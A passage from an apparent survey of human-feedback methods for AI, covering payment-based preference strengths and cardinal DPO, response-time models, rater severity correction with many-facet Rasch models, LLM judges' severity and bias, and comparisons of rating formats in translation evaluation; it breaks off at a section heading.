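Raters already use money to compare unlike things, so Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, ask them how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. To justify collecting such data, they first prove that no training algorithm that is given only which answer is better for each prompt can always select the best available model, however much data it has.

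To prove this, suppose two models differ only in how they answer the ibuprofen question and a request to polish a job application. Model 1 gives the better medical answer and model 2 writes the better application. A clinic and a careers service each want to choose between the models. They agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they collect identical data, but the clinic cares more about the medical answer and the careers service cares more about the application. Any algorithm will return the same model to both, even though one of them needs the other model.

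The theorem does not show how often this happens. Ordinal data are enough if one model is better on every prompt, but trade-offs seem to be common. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test pairs while they trained a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. By the end, the loss had fallen on average but risen on 27 of the pairs.

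The theorem covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so it does not prove that raters must give numbers. The clinic could reveal its priorities with a single choice, by saying that it would rather have the better medical answer with the worse application than the reverse. Kaufmann and colleagues note that under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of differences is enough to recover the values, apart from their zero point and unit. A designer could therefore show raters two pairs of answers and ask which improvement matters more. Raters would have to read four answers for each judgment, but they would not have to invent a number.

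#### From payments to a reward

Whitfill and Slocum train the reward r to reproduce the payments. If w is what a rater would pay to move from answer y to answer y′ for prompt x, they minimise the sum of

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

over all the judgments. A payment of $5 asks for a gap five times as large as a payment of $1. They prove that with enough data, maximising this reward selects the best model, provided that stated payments equal true differences in value and that every dollar is worth the same. They also have a version for DPO, which I will call payment-based DPO here, although their own name for it is cardinal DPO.

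Five hired raters compared pairs of answers from Arena and HH-RLHF. They put the better answer on top and typed the most they would pay for it. Some instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The final dataset holds more than 25,000 judgments and includes both kinds of number. The raters said that adding a payment took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

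#### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, raters compared two models that differed on only three prompts. They chose the better answer to each prompt, stated their payments and then said which model they preferred overall. Payment-based DPO selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. Ordinary DPO in effect picks whichever model gave the better answer to two of the three prompts, so it fails when the third prompt matters more to the rater than the other two together.

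The whole advantage comes from the 48 cases in which the methods disagreed. Payment-based DPO was right in 44 of them and ordinary DPO in 16. Both counted as right in 12 cases, apparently because the rater liked the two models equally. Without those, payment-based DPO leads clearly, by 32 cases to 4. But the same people gave the payments and the overall verdict, and someone who has just typed $10, $1 and $1 may simply add them up to reach the verdict. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

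In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the raters and supplied the exact difference in value for every pair. Payment-based DPO reached a 50% higher average reward than ordinary DPO. This shows that preference strength is useful when it is measured perfectly, but the experiment did not test whether people can measure it that well.

The third experiment used the human data to train a language model with seven billion parameters.

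| Test | Ordinary DPO | Payment-based DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer that raters preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

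The two methods were almost equal on new choices. Payment-based DPO did better on substance and worse on style, as one would hope if payments direct training towards the differences that matter. But both models were close to chance on most of these tests, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error. The style figures match 6 and 5 correct out of 9, so they may rest on very few pairs. The results also depend heavily on how strongly training penalises drift from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, payment-based DPO favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and ordinary DPO 50%, but with a stronger one both fell to 34%.

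The payment-weighted test favours the method that trained on payments, because it uses the same kind of data. If raters overpay for long answers, a model that learns this habit will score well. The same problem affects another test, in which payment-based DPO predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO also never learned the scale of the payments. A model whose gaps were all twice the payments would capture relative strength perfectly, yet its squared error would be as large as that of a model that always predicted zero. A correlation between predicted gaps and payments would be fairer. The weighting by Claude's judgments is more independent, and the advantage under that weighting was three points.

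#### Are the payments real strengths?

No rater paid real money, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics which finds that hypothetical and real payments are not very different. Overstating every payment by the same factor is harmless because the unit of reward is arbitrary. It is a problem if raters overstate some kinds of payment more than others, for example by naming large sums for safety warnings because this seems responsible. The raters also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to guess what most others would answer. Even so, they agreed on only about 67% of a separate set of pairs.

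Raters value a dollar differently, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's payments by their standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying the reward by a constant changes nothing, but the theorem allows only one constant for the whole reward, not a different one for each rater. Suppose Ivo states payments of $2, $10 and $30 for three improvements, and Jana states $0.20, $1 and $3 for three others. After the division, their numbers are identical. This is right if Jana merely uses smaller sums to express equally strong preferences. But if Ivo judged medical answers and Jana judged greetings, the division wrongly gives adding a vital warning the same weight as making a greeting friendlier.

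Assigning pairs at random makes the raters' batches similar, but the division still assumes that all raters' true values are equally spread out. If a rater really cares more about quality, the division removes that extra weight. The training data cannot show which explanation is right, because only one person judged each pair.

### Response time

Response time is attractive because it costs nothing to record and raters do not have to describe their preferences. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it clearly favours one option. The evidence after time t is

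E(t) = μt + B(t)

where μ is the difference in value between the two answers and B(t) is random noise that starts at zero. The person chooses the first answer when E reaches a and the second when it reaches −a. A large a describes a cautious person, who needs more evidence.

The evidence moves quickly towards one boundary when the answers differ greatly and wanders when they are nearly equal, so choices between similar answers take longer on average. The chance of choosing the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−2aμ)), as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the average decision time is a × tanh(aμ)/μ, where tanh is a function that levels off at 1. In the table, a is 1. The last column, derived from formulas in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025), shows how many choices without times give as much information about the difference as one choice with a time.

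| Difference in value | Better answer chosen | Average decision time | Value of one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

Decision times are therefore most useful when choices give little information about the strength of a preference. As the difference grows from 2 to 3, the win rate barely changes, but the decision time falls by almost a third. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reports the same pattern and gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Their choices are nearly all the same, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one.

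#### A loss with guarantees

If Y is 1 when the rater chooses the first answer and −1 otherwise, and a is 1, the difference in value equals the average of Y divided by the average decision time. A developer could estimate the average time t for each pair and minimise (Y − rt)², where r is the predicted difference. But any error in t then distorts r directly. Sawarni and colleagues instead minimise

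(Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt)²

where T is the observed decision time and r₀ is a first estimate of the difference, based on choices alone. If r₀ and r are both correct, the terms with t cancel and leave Y − Tr, which averages zero whatever t is. Small errors in t and r₀ therefore have very little effect on the result.

For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, the variance of the estimate provably grows only linearly with the size of the rewards when response times are used, but exponentially with choices alone. The new loss also did better in experiments, including one with about 500,000 images. However, all the response times were simulated with the drift-diffusion model, so the experiments do not test whether human raters follow that model.

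#### What happened with real raters

Kaufmann and colleagues designed their method mainly for response times. It uses only the order of the times within a group, such as one rater's judgments, so it isn't affected if one rater is always slower than another. In simulations where groups differed in speed, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match the accuracy of a method that used choices alone. A method that used the raw times did worse than one that ignored them.

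On MultiPref, however, real response times did not help. The reward model scored 47.2% on RewardBench 2, below the 52.6% for choices alone and about the same as with a random order. Within one rater's judgments, the correlation between time and agreement among the four raters was −0.08. The correlation between time and text length was 0.47, so the times mostly reflected reading. Comparing only texts of similar length did not help either, and the correlation with agreement shrank to −0.05. Length had accounted for part of the little information the times contained, because longer texts tended to produce slightly weaker preferences.

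This was a hard test, because the recorded times also included marking the strength of the preference, judging separate properties and writing a justification. A simpler task might give better results, but reading time will remain a problem for chatbot answers. If a rater reads for a minute and decides in two seconds, a small change in reading speed hides any change in decision time. Raters may also make up their minds halfway through an answer, so having them press a button when they finish reading would not separate reading from deciding.

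Careless raters are another danger when response time is used to measure preference strength, since someone who clicks immediately seems to have very strong preferences. Comparing times within each rater corrects for raters who are consistently fast or slow, but not for a rater who reads some pairs and clicks through others without reading them.

Even perfect response times would not give a better unit for preference strength than choices do, because the drift-diffusion model also measures value relative to noise. A rater may spot a misspelling in a second but need a minute to check whether a drug dose is correct, and the faster choice would then count as the stronger preference.

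A designer can easily test whether response times reflect preference strength by looking at the pairs that raters judged twice in the pilot. Raters should choose faster and more consistently when their preference is stronger, so a rater's quick choices should match on the retest more often than their slow choices about texts of similar length. If they do not, the times are useful only for finding raters who click before they could have read the answers.

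## Calibrating raters and correcting for severity

Two raters can report the same judgment in different numbers, whether they give payments, grades or ordinary ratings. Test publishers have long faced this problem, because a student's essay mark should not depend on who reads the essay. They train raters to use the scale in the same way, then correct statistically for the differences that remain. Developers can do both with preference data, but only if they plan for it before they assign work to raters.

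### Four ways raters differ

Suppose five raters score the same 100 answers for accuracy and for tone, on a scale from 1 to 7. They score a random half of the answers in the first week and the rest in the eighth.

| Rater | Mean score | Standard deviation | Correlation between accuracy and tone | Mean in week 8 minus week 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 4.8 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Lena | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
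| Marco | 4.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Nora | 4.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Omar | 4.8 | 1.3 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

Everyone scored the same answers, so differences in quality cannot explain the differences between the rows. Lena is severe, scoring each answer about a point lower than Kim does. Marco stays near the middle of the scale, which makes him look lenient on bad answers and severe on good ones. Other raters favour the ends. A small spread can also mean that a rater does not notice differences in quality, so the designer should check whether Marco ranks the answers in the same order as the others.

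Nora shows a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences the scores on every criterion. Some correlation between criteria is natural, because people who know a subject often write about it clearly. Nora's correlation is suspicious only because the other raters' scores for the same answers show a much weaker one. Omar's standards have drifted. His average over the whole period matches Kim's, so a single summary at the end of the project would not show the change.

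### Standardising, and where it fails

The usual correction is to subtract each rater's mean from their scores and divide by their standard deviation, as Mathur and colleagues did with the translation ratings. This works well if all raters score the same items, but it can remove real differences in quality if they score different ones.

Suppose rater A scores three strong answers 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, while rater B scores three weak ones 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. If the two raters are equally severe, this removes a real gap of four points. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the gap was real, because a lenient rater and a severe rater could have given these same scores to equally good answers.

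Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, shows how this problem affects a machine translation competition that ranked systems by standardised scores. In a batch with raw scores of 25, 50, 50 and 75, a translation with a 50 gets a standardised score of 0. If one of the other translations is terrible and the scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the 50 becomes 0.39. If one is excellent and the scores are 25, 50, 75 and 100, it becomes −0.39. A system can therefore gain or lose depending on which translations share its batch.

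The organisers had once given every batch the same proportion of translations from each system, which evened out such effects. From 2019 they filled many batches with whole documents, each translated by one system, so that raters could judge sentences in context. A batch no longer had to include every system. In 2020, the share of batches containing a human translation ranged from 8% to 73% across the language pairs translated out of English. In simulations based on the real data, Knowles found that very good or very bad systems could change the ranking of the others.

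Random assignment makes standardising safer, provided each rater scores enough items. Suppose one rater's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and severity varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average quality of a random batch of n answers has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Subtracting the batch mean replaces the severity error of 0.3 with an error of 0.1 if each rater scores 100 answers, but 0.33 if each scores nine. Sentences from the same document tend to be similar in quality, so averaging them reduces this error less than averaging the same number of independent sentences.

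### Linking items

Linking items, which several raters score, provide the missing information. Suppose A still averages 7 and B still averages 3 on the answers each scores alone, but both also score a shared set.

| A's mean on shared answers | B's mean on shared answers | How much more severe B is | Real gap between their own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
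| 4 | 6 | −2 | 6 |

In the last row, B is the more lenient rater, so the raw scores understate the gap. A handful of shared answers is too few to tell these cases apart reliably. If each rating contains random error with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated difference in severity has a standard error of 0.63 with five shared answers and 0.20 with 50. The shared answers should also cover the whole scale, since a severe and a lenient rater may both give top marks to an excellent answer.

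In the 2022 round of the translation competition, several raters scored the same calibration sets of translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, found that the raters used the scale in very different ways. A developer with such a set can calculate each rater's mean and standard deviation from the shared items alone and use them to standardise that rater's other scores. The correction then doesn't depend on which raters received better answers.

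In *Speech MOS Multi-Task Learning and Rater Bias Correction*, Akrami and Gamper (2022) use every recording in a dataset that more than one rater scored, instead of a special set. They calculate the average difference between each rater's scores and other raters' mean scores for the same recordings, then subtract it from all of that rater's scores. A second version also stretches or shrinks the scores to correct for raters who favour the middle or the ends of the scale. They tested both versions on 29,294 speech recordings with at least ten ratings each. For most raters, the correction brought their scores closer to the average of a separate group of raters.

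The second version, which also rescales the scores, can seem better than it is because compressing the scale makes prediction errors smaller. When Akrami and Gamper corrected the human scores in a test set, a speech model's predictions correlated with them at 0.80 under either version, up from 0.77. The typical prediction error fell from 0.59 to 0.53 with simple subtraction and to 0.39 with rescaling. Since rescaling did not raise the correlation any further, much of the extra fall in error probably comes from fitting a line to noisy scores, which pulls them towards the average.

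Both versions also treat the other raters, who may themselves be unusually severe, as the standard. This hardly matters with many raters per item, but with two or three it is better to estimate all the raters' severities together.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The standard tool for this is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the outputs and the severity of the raters at the same time. For each pair of neighbouring categories, k and k − 1, it assumes that

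log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives category k rather than the one below. On the right, θ is the quality of the output, δ is the difficulty of the criterion and ρ is the severity of the rater. A criterion is difficult if outputs rarely score well on it. Completeness, for example, might be more difficult than grammar. The threshold τ_k lets some categories be harder to reach than others. All four terms are in log-odds units, or logits. One extra logit of severity divides the odds of the higher category by about 2.7.

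Suppose a five-point scale has thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the criterion has a difficulty of 0. An answer with a quality of 1 gets an average score of 3.9 from a rater with a severity of 0, and 3.0 from a rater with a severity of 1. An answer with a quality of 4 gets 4.9 from the first rater and 4.8 from the second. The second rater's severity lowers the first answer's average by 0.9 points but the second answer's by only 0.1, because the scale stops at 5. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every score cannot reproduce this pattern.

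A more flexible version gives each rater separate thresholds, so it can capture whether a rater favors the middle of the scale or the ends. Raters with widely spaced thresholds stay near the middle. If the thresholds above are twice as far apart for one rater, that rater's chance of giving a mediocre answer a 3 rises from 40% to 56%, and the chance of a 1 or a 5 falls from 11% to 2%.

#### Why the raters must be connected

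Adding one logit to the quality of every output and the severity of every rater leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Software handles this by fixing one value, for example by setting the average severity to zero. But if two groups of raters share no outputs, we can add a logit to the severities in one group and the quality of the outputs it rated, and the predictions still don't change. The data therefore cannot show which group is more severe. To compare all raters, every pair must be linked by shared outputs, either directly or through a chain of other raters.

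Collecting several ratings per item does not guarantee that all raters are linked. If raters 1 to 5 always rate one set of answers and raters 6 to 10 another, every answer has five ratings, but the two groups are not linked. Comparisons of severity also become less precise as the chain linking two raters gets longer. If raters A and B are linked only through C, and the severity differences between A and C and between C and B each have a standard error of 0.2, the difference between A and B has a standard error of about 0.28.

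#### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the criteria all reflect one underlying quality, that raters are equally precise, and that each rater's severity stays the same across outputs, criteria and the course of the project. It also assumes that a rater's scores are independent of one another, given quality, difficulty and severity. The halo effect violates this last assumption. If Nora forms one impression of an answer and records it under four criteria, the model treats her scores as four independent pieces of evidence and understates the uncertainty about the answer's quality.

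Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor model fit as information about the raters, the items or the concept being measured. Most statisticians would instead choose a more flexible model. The Rasch approach is useful for developers because a rater who does not fit the model may be careless or may be judging something the others overlook.

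### Two studies of rater effects in AI evaluation

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the Rasch model to ratings from an early OpenAI summarization project. Fifteen trained raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four seven-point criteria. Some raters were consistently lenient, others were consistently severe, and rater 10 often gave scores near the middle of the scale.

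T5, which was not trained with human feedback, had the highest raw average of any language model. After correction for rater severity, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw ranking was misleading because some models had lenient raters and others had severe ones.

The data are weak evidence that the models trained with human feedback were really better. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a severe rater should have lowered every model's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate Rasch model for each source because they could not estimate one that included all of them. They don't describe putting the 19 resulting scales on a common zero, so some of the change in ranking may come from the method. Only 371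 summaries, or about 20 per source, had more than one rater, which is little overlap for estimating 15 severities. They present the work as a proof of concept, and it does show which raters deserve a closer look.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, used a simpler design and got a more convincing result. They studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews on nine criteria, such as latency and audio quality. They worked in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks, between March and August 2026. Reviewer A scored part of every batch, reviewer B scored about half of each batch after joining in May, and reviewer C helped with only one.

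The batch an interview came from explained 1.4% of the variance in its overall score, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. Reviewer B scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A. As B took on half of the work, this severity cancelled out the agent's progress in the raw averages, which rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After correction for reviewer severity, the scores rose by 0.10 a month. A's scores alone, which need no correction, rose by 0.12.

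B's severity depended on the criterion, so a single adjustment for leniency would not have been enough. B scored 1.40 standard deviations below A on latency, but only 0.13 below on the structure of the conversation. If the firm had raised all of B's scores by 0.79, latency would still have been 0.61 too low and structure would have become 0.66 too high, and the firm might have repaired the wrong part of the agent. The reviewers disagreed most about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all about events such as a frozen video. B was also less likely than A to report a critical failure, despite being stricter on the overall score.

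The reviewers scored different interviews from each batch, so the correction assumes that neither received harder cases. The gap between their scores also varied from 0.53 to 0.90 across nine batches, more than chance would explain. This variation matters little for a trend over several months but could distort a comparison between two single batches. The study cannot rule out that both reviewers relaxed their standards together. Because it had effectively two reviewers, it also cannot show how large the differences between reviewers usually are.

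### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and these models also differ in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. But each model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who looked only at correlations would have seen little difference between the models. On four sets of English essays, the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, whereas two trained people differed by about 1%.

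Severity also changed between model versions, with scores shifting by 19 to 133 points across the five version changes that Sunkavalli tested. A developer who switched versions halfway through a project could mistake the largest shift for a sharp decline in quality. The findings on halo are less clear. A first comparison suggested that the models were at least as prone to it as trained people, but a comparison on the same essays and criteria suggested that they were less prone. Asking for each criterion's score in a separate request roughly halved the effect in six of the cheaper models. Judging one property at a time may also have helped the human raters in the RankME experiment by reducing halo.

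Without correction, the models' typical error was 191 points. Subtracting each model's average deviation from the human scores on ten essays reduced it to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it only to 160. Most of the remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, which no adjustment for severity can remove.

Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on a scale of hate speech built from human ratings. All nine labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median person. Their thresholds varied with the group a comment attacked. Four of the models chose the more hateful categories less readily when the questions came in reverse order. On some questions, the models agreed closely even though they did not use the answer categories in a sensible order.

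*Judging the Judges* reports a Rasch analysis in which a language model matched a human expert's overall severity on writing tests, so models are not always stricter or more lenient than people. Instructions can affect scores as much as the choice of model does. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), changing the scoring protocol shifted four models' average scores by different amounts, from 22 to 46 points out of 100.

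Pairwise comparison cancels out a judge model's severity, but not its bias towards particular models. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that GPT-4 as a judge added 0.41 to the log-odds of models from its own family, enough for such a model to win 60% of its comparisons with an equally good model from another family. They give no margin of error for the 0.41. They also point out that collecting more comparisons from the same judge makes the result look more precise without correcting the bias.

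### When does correction erase real disagreement?

A severe rater may use lower numbers to express the same opinion as other raters, or may think the answers are worse. In the second case, correcting the scores misrepresents the rater's opinion. Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's advice on fasting from 1 to 7, and the developer blocks any answer with an average below 4. Six raters give such answers a 5 and four give them a 3. A correction for severity moves every rater's score to 4.2. The answers pass, and the developer can't tell from the corrected data that four of the ten raters would have blocked them.

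Leaving the scores uncorrected also causes problems. If only one rater sees each answer, whether it gets a 5 or a 3 depends on which rater it is randomly assigned. A developer would block 40% of the answers because of who read them, and a reward model would learn from score differences that have nothing to do with the text. This does not represent the minority's view fairly either, because it affects a random selection of answers.

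Supporters of the Rasch model add that it does not require raters to agree. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that raters with different severities should give different scores to the same comment. Each rater does need to interpret the questions consistently, so that the severity estimate describes that person's style. The correction does not change any rater's ranking of the answers, and the developer can study the severities instead of discarding them.

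This defence works for raters who differ only in their overall level. It fails when they rank the answers differently, for example because some value caution and others value directness. The model has one quality value for each answer, so a minority's ranking counts as error. If the designer then retrains or removes the raters who fit worst, the minority's view disappears from the data. For racism labels, *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* instead groups raters who share a perspective and estimates a separate scale for each group, so every text has one score per group.

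Chew and colleagues suggest that when a task has no single right answer, a developer may do better to model individual raters or the whole spread of answers than to combine the labels. Many chatbot ratings call for both approaches because they involve matters of fact, such as a drug dose, as well as matters of taste, such as tone.

The designer can look for the difference by checking what a rater is severe about. If the four strict raters also score poems and code two points lower than everyone else does, they probably use the scale differently. If they are strict only about fasting, they probably hold a view about fasting. In doubtful cases, the designer can ask, "Would you want a friend to receive this advice?" If raters who gave the advice a low score say yes, they are using the scale severely. Otherwise, they do think the advice is poor.

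Whether to correct for severity also depends on how the developer will use the scores. Correcting for a rater's general severity removes differences caused by which rater happened to be assigned, and it loses little information when the developer is comparing models or training a reward model on differences between answers to one prompt. To estimate how many people find an answer unacceptable, the developer should use the uncorrected judgments of a representative group. In either case, the developer should keep the raw scores and rater identities in the dataset, because nobody can reconstruct them from corrected averages.

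### Running the calibration

Assigning items to raters carefully reduces the need for correction. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) describes a design in which one rater scores every system's output for a given input, one output at a time, so a severe rater lowers all the systems' scores together. The design does not remove differences in spread, halo or drift, or make scores comparable between inputs that different people rated.

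Before the real task, each rater should score about 30 training items for which experienced raters have agreed on scores and written down their reasons. Some items should be good on one criterion and bad on another, such as a friendly, well-written answer that recommends a dangerous dose. A rater who gives that answer a low score for tone as well as accuracy is showing a halo effect. The training items should not include the reference items that stay on screen during the task, because raters could copy their scores.

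Feedback should name the criterion and explain the agreed score. Telling reviewer B to be more generous might have raised B's scores on all nine criteria, including those on which the two reviewers already agreed. The rater should then score new items, since rescoring the same ones would mostly test memory. A rater who is still severe but consistent can start work, because a stable difference is easy to correct afterwards. Pressing such a rater to match the others may teach them to guess the majority's answer.

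During the task, a share of every batch should go to two raters, with the pairs changing so that shared answers connect all the raters. Suppose 20 raters score 500 answers each, and a second rater scores a random 10% of the answers. This adds 10% to the cost and gives each rater about 100 shared answers. If the random error in a rating is one point, the average difference between a rater and their partners has a standard error of about 0.14 points. The designer should estimate severity separately for each criterion, and at least one rater should work on all the batches, as reviewer A did.

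Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the raters with the most extreme 5% of values on each measure. This rule always flags someone in a large group, even if all the raters are good, and it makes little sense for a group of 15. A fixed limit is more useful, such as half a point of severity on a seven-point scale, as long as the gap is also clearly larger than its standard error.

Overlap reveals when one rater drifts away from the others, but not when all of them drift together. To detect that, the designer can add items to each batch that have agreed scores and are new to the rater. If a rater's scores usually differ from the agreed ones by about a point, roughly 30 such items give an 80% chance of detecting a drift of half a point, and about 125 give the same chance for a quarter of a point. The surrounding answers should be of similar quality each time, because a stronger batch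 can also lower the scores of these items. When the rater is a model, the designer should run the same check before every change of version. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest needed about 100.

Finally, the designer should test the correction on shared answers that were not used to estimate it. If two raters' corrected scores for these answers are no closer than their raw scores, either the estimated severities are mostly noise or the raters disagree about something other than how high to score overall. Having both raters score more of the same answers would help if the problem is noise. If the problem is another disagreement, the designer needs to ask the raters why they disagree.

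## Comparing the formats on the same items

Training and calibration can improve any format, but they do not show whether a different format would have worked better. A designer who wants to know that needs studies in which people judged the same outputs in two or more formats. Researchers have judged success in these studies by how well raters agree with one another, how well they agree with experts, or how well a model trained on the judgments performs. A format can do well on one of these measures but not another, since raters can agree closely and still be wrong.

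### When ratings and choices disagree

Choosing and pricing can give opposite results, as with the gambles mentioned earlier. A related effect is the difference between joint and separate evaluation, which *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) traces to work by Hsee in 1996. Some qualities, like the missing kidney warning in the earlier example, are hard to judge without a comparison. Suppose answer A lists three drug interactions in polished prose, and answer B lists six but contains a typo. Someone who reads A alone may not know whether three is a lot, so their score mostly reflects the prose. Someone who sees both answers can tell that six is better than three. Careful raters could therefore score A higher when they read each answer alone, but choose B when they compare the two.

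Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for such disagreements in judgments of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. People rated single answers from 1 to 7. Independently, people compared pairs of answers and either chose the better one or called them equal. Bansal and colleagues then turned the ratings into choices, so that a 5 beats a 4. The two formats disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons with human judges and 59.4% of 42,000 comparisons with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

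Many of these disagreements may not be reversals. A pair counted as inconsistent if one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and ties between ratings were likely because about 80% of the scores were above 4. Noise probably explains many others. One person's rating differed by an average of 1.08 points from the rounded mean of three other people's ratings, enough to turn a one-point lead into a tie. Even when everyone used the choice format, one person agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time. That figure includes half credit for cases where only one side called a tie, and the 58% includes none, so we cannot subtract one from the other. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would have to collect judgments in each format twice and count the contradictions within formats as well as between them.

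Bansal and colleagues do describe cases that look like an effect of joint evaluation, in which raters gave the denser answer a higher score but chose the more accurate one in a direct comparison. They also found that the format of the final test affects how reward models compare. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of several Alpaca answers. When people judged the results by choosing, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate 11.2 points above plain Alpaca's, and the one trained on ratings raised it 5.3 points. When people judged by rating, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A one-point gap means little, but a developer who tested only with choices would have concluded that the reward model trained on choices was clearly better.

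Ratings and choices agreed much better in a later dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025). Its raters saw two answers together, rated each on a five-point scale, and then said which was better and by how much. The difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlated with the graded preference at 0.90. Raters still leaned towards one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings, so the choice added detail that the ratings had missed. Part of the improvement comes from averaging several raters and dropping outliers. But the raters also saw both answers throughout and could make their preference match the ratings they had just given. The correlation therefore does not show that ratings of answers seen one at a time would agree with choices.

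### Translation: marking errors before scoring

The most careful comparisons of formats come from machine translation, where researchers need reliable rankings of many systems for an annual competition. In direct scoring, a rater gives each translation a number from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained specialist marks every error, assigns it a category and labels it minor or major. The translation loses one point for each minor error and five for each major one.

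In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested a format between the two. With this format, called ESA, the rater marks minor and major errors without categorizing them, then gives a score from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. Two groups used ESA and a third used MQM on the same English-to-German translations, produced by 12 systems and a human translator. They judged each format mainly by whether it ranked the translations in the same order as an earlier MQM campaign by other specialists.

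| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems in the same order as in the earlier campaign | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Correlation between two groups of raters | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Correlation of the same raters' scores after two months | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Damaged translation scored below the original | 86% | 78% |
| Rater marked the damage | 56% | 76% |
| Typical time per passage | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |

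The MQM specialists also earned twice as much per hour. At these speeds, an ESA judgment costs about a third as much as an MQM one.

The damaged translations, in which Kocmi and colleagues had replaced part of the text with random words, are the clearest test of accuracy because the right answer is known. ESA raters marked the damage less often but lowered the score more reliably, probably because they could take an error into account without marking it.

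The agreement figures are weaker evidence. When the same raters scored items again, their two sets of scores agreed less under ESA (rank correlation 0.15) than under MQM (0.21), although Kocmi and colleagues write that ESA did better on every measure. The figure of 0.28 for two MQM groups comes from comparing the new specialists with those in the earlier campaign, who used different software and marked more than six times as many errors.

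Direct scores matched the earlier ranking less well, but they came from the original competition, so the raters and the software differed as well as the format. A better test uses only the ESA data. Kocmi and colleagues applied the MQM formula to the errors that raters had marked and compared the results with the scores the same raters chose. For single passages, the chosen scores correlated more closely with the earlier campaign in both groups, at 0.23 against 0.17 in the first and 0.25 against 0.24 in the second. Asking for a score therefore seems to add information beyond the list of errors, though very little in the second group.

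The choice of raters can matter as much as the format. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) introduces RATE, a protocol that relies on highly skilled professional translators. The competition's own ESA raters found only 21% of the errors that the RATE translators marked, while another group following the same ESA protocol found 52%.

### Translation: one output or several in view

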